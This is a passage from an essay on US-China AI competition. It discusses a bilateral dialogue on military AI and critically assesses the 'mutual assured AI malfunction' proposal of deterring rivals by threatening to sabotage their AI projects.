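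Nothing the two governments have announced limits compute, training or the pace of development, so each is still under pressure to match the other. Bessent said that competition would continue and that American laboratories had to keep their lead as the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. The dialogue may still be a useful start, since officials who have exchanged test methods and incident reports would find it easier to negotiate inspections later.

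### Deterrence by threat of sabotage

In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang (2025) propose a way to restrain a rival without trusting it. If a country came close to dominating the world through AI, they expect its rivals to sabotage it because they would see its success as a threat to their survival. Knowing this, no country would try. They call this "mutual assured AI malfunction", after the mutual assured destruction of nuclear deterrence, and think it already describes relations between the major powers.

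The threats would escalate in steps. A country would begin by spying on its rival's project, then covertly damage its training runs or equipment, then attack it openly with cyber weapons, and as a last resort bomb its data centres. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest that governments announce these steps in advance and keep data centres away from cities.

If a democracy could credibly threaten to disable any AI project that was about to win, it would not have to match an autocracy's concentration of compute. Data centres are vulnerable, as Iran's strikes on Amazon's sites in the Gulf showed. But nuclear deterrence depends on an act that everyone can recognise, whereas progress in AI is gradual and mostly invisible from outside. A government might act too late if it waited for proof, or attack an ordinary data centre if it acted on suspicion. Automated research makes the timing harder to judge,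 because the decisive advance could happen within months on chips that were already running.

Sabotage may also only delay an AI project. The Stuxnet computer worm destroyed around a thousand Iranian centrifuges in 2009 and 2010, but Iran went on to install many more. An AI project can keep copies of its model in several places and move its work to other sites, and China's national computing network may eventually make this easier. Stopping such a project for good could require strikes across a large part of the country, and a president might reasonably fear that a nuclear power would retaliate.

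The United States and China can each threaten to sabotage the other's AI projects. The United States is the most likely target because it has most of the world's AI compute and the leading projects. If the American government relied on sabotage to stop a Chinese project, it would have to accept that China could make the same threat against OpenAI or Anthropic, even if those companies were only trying to stay ahead.
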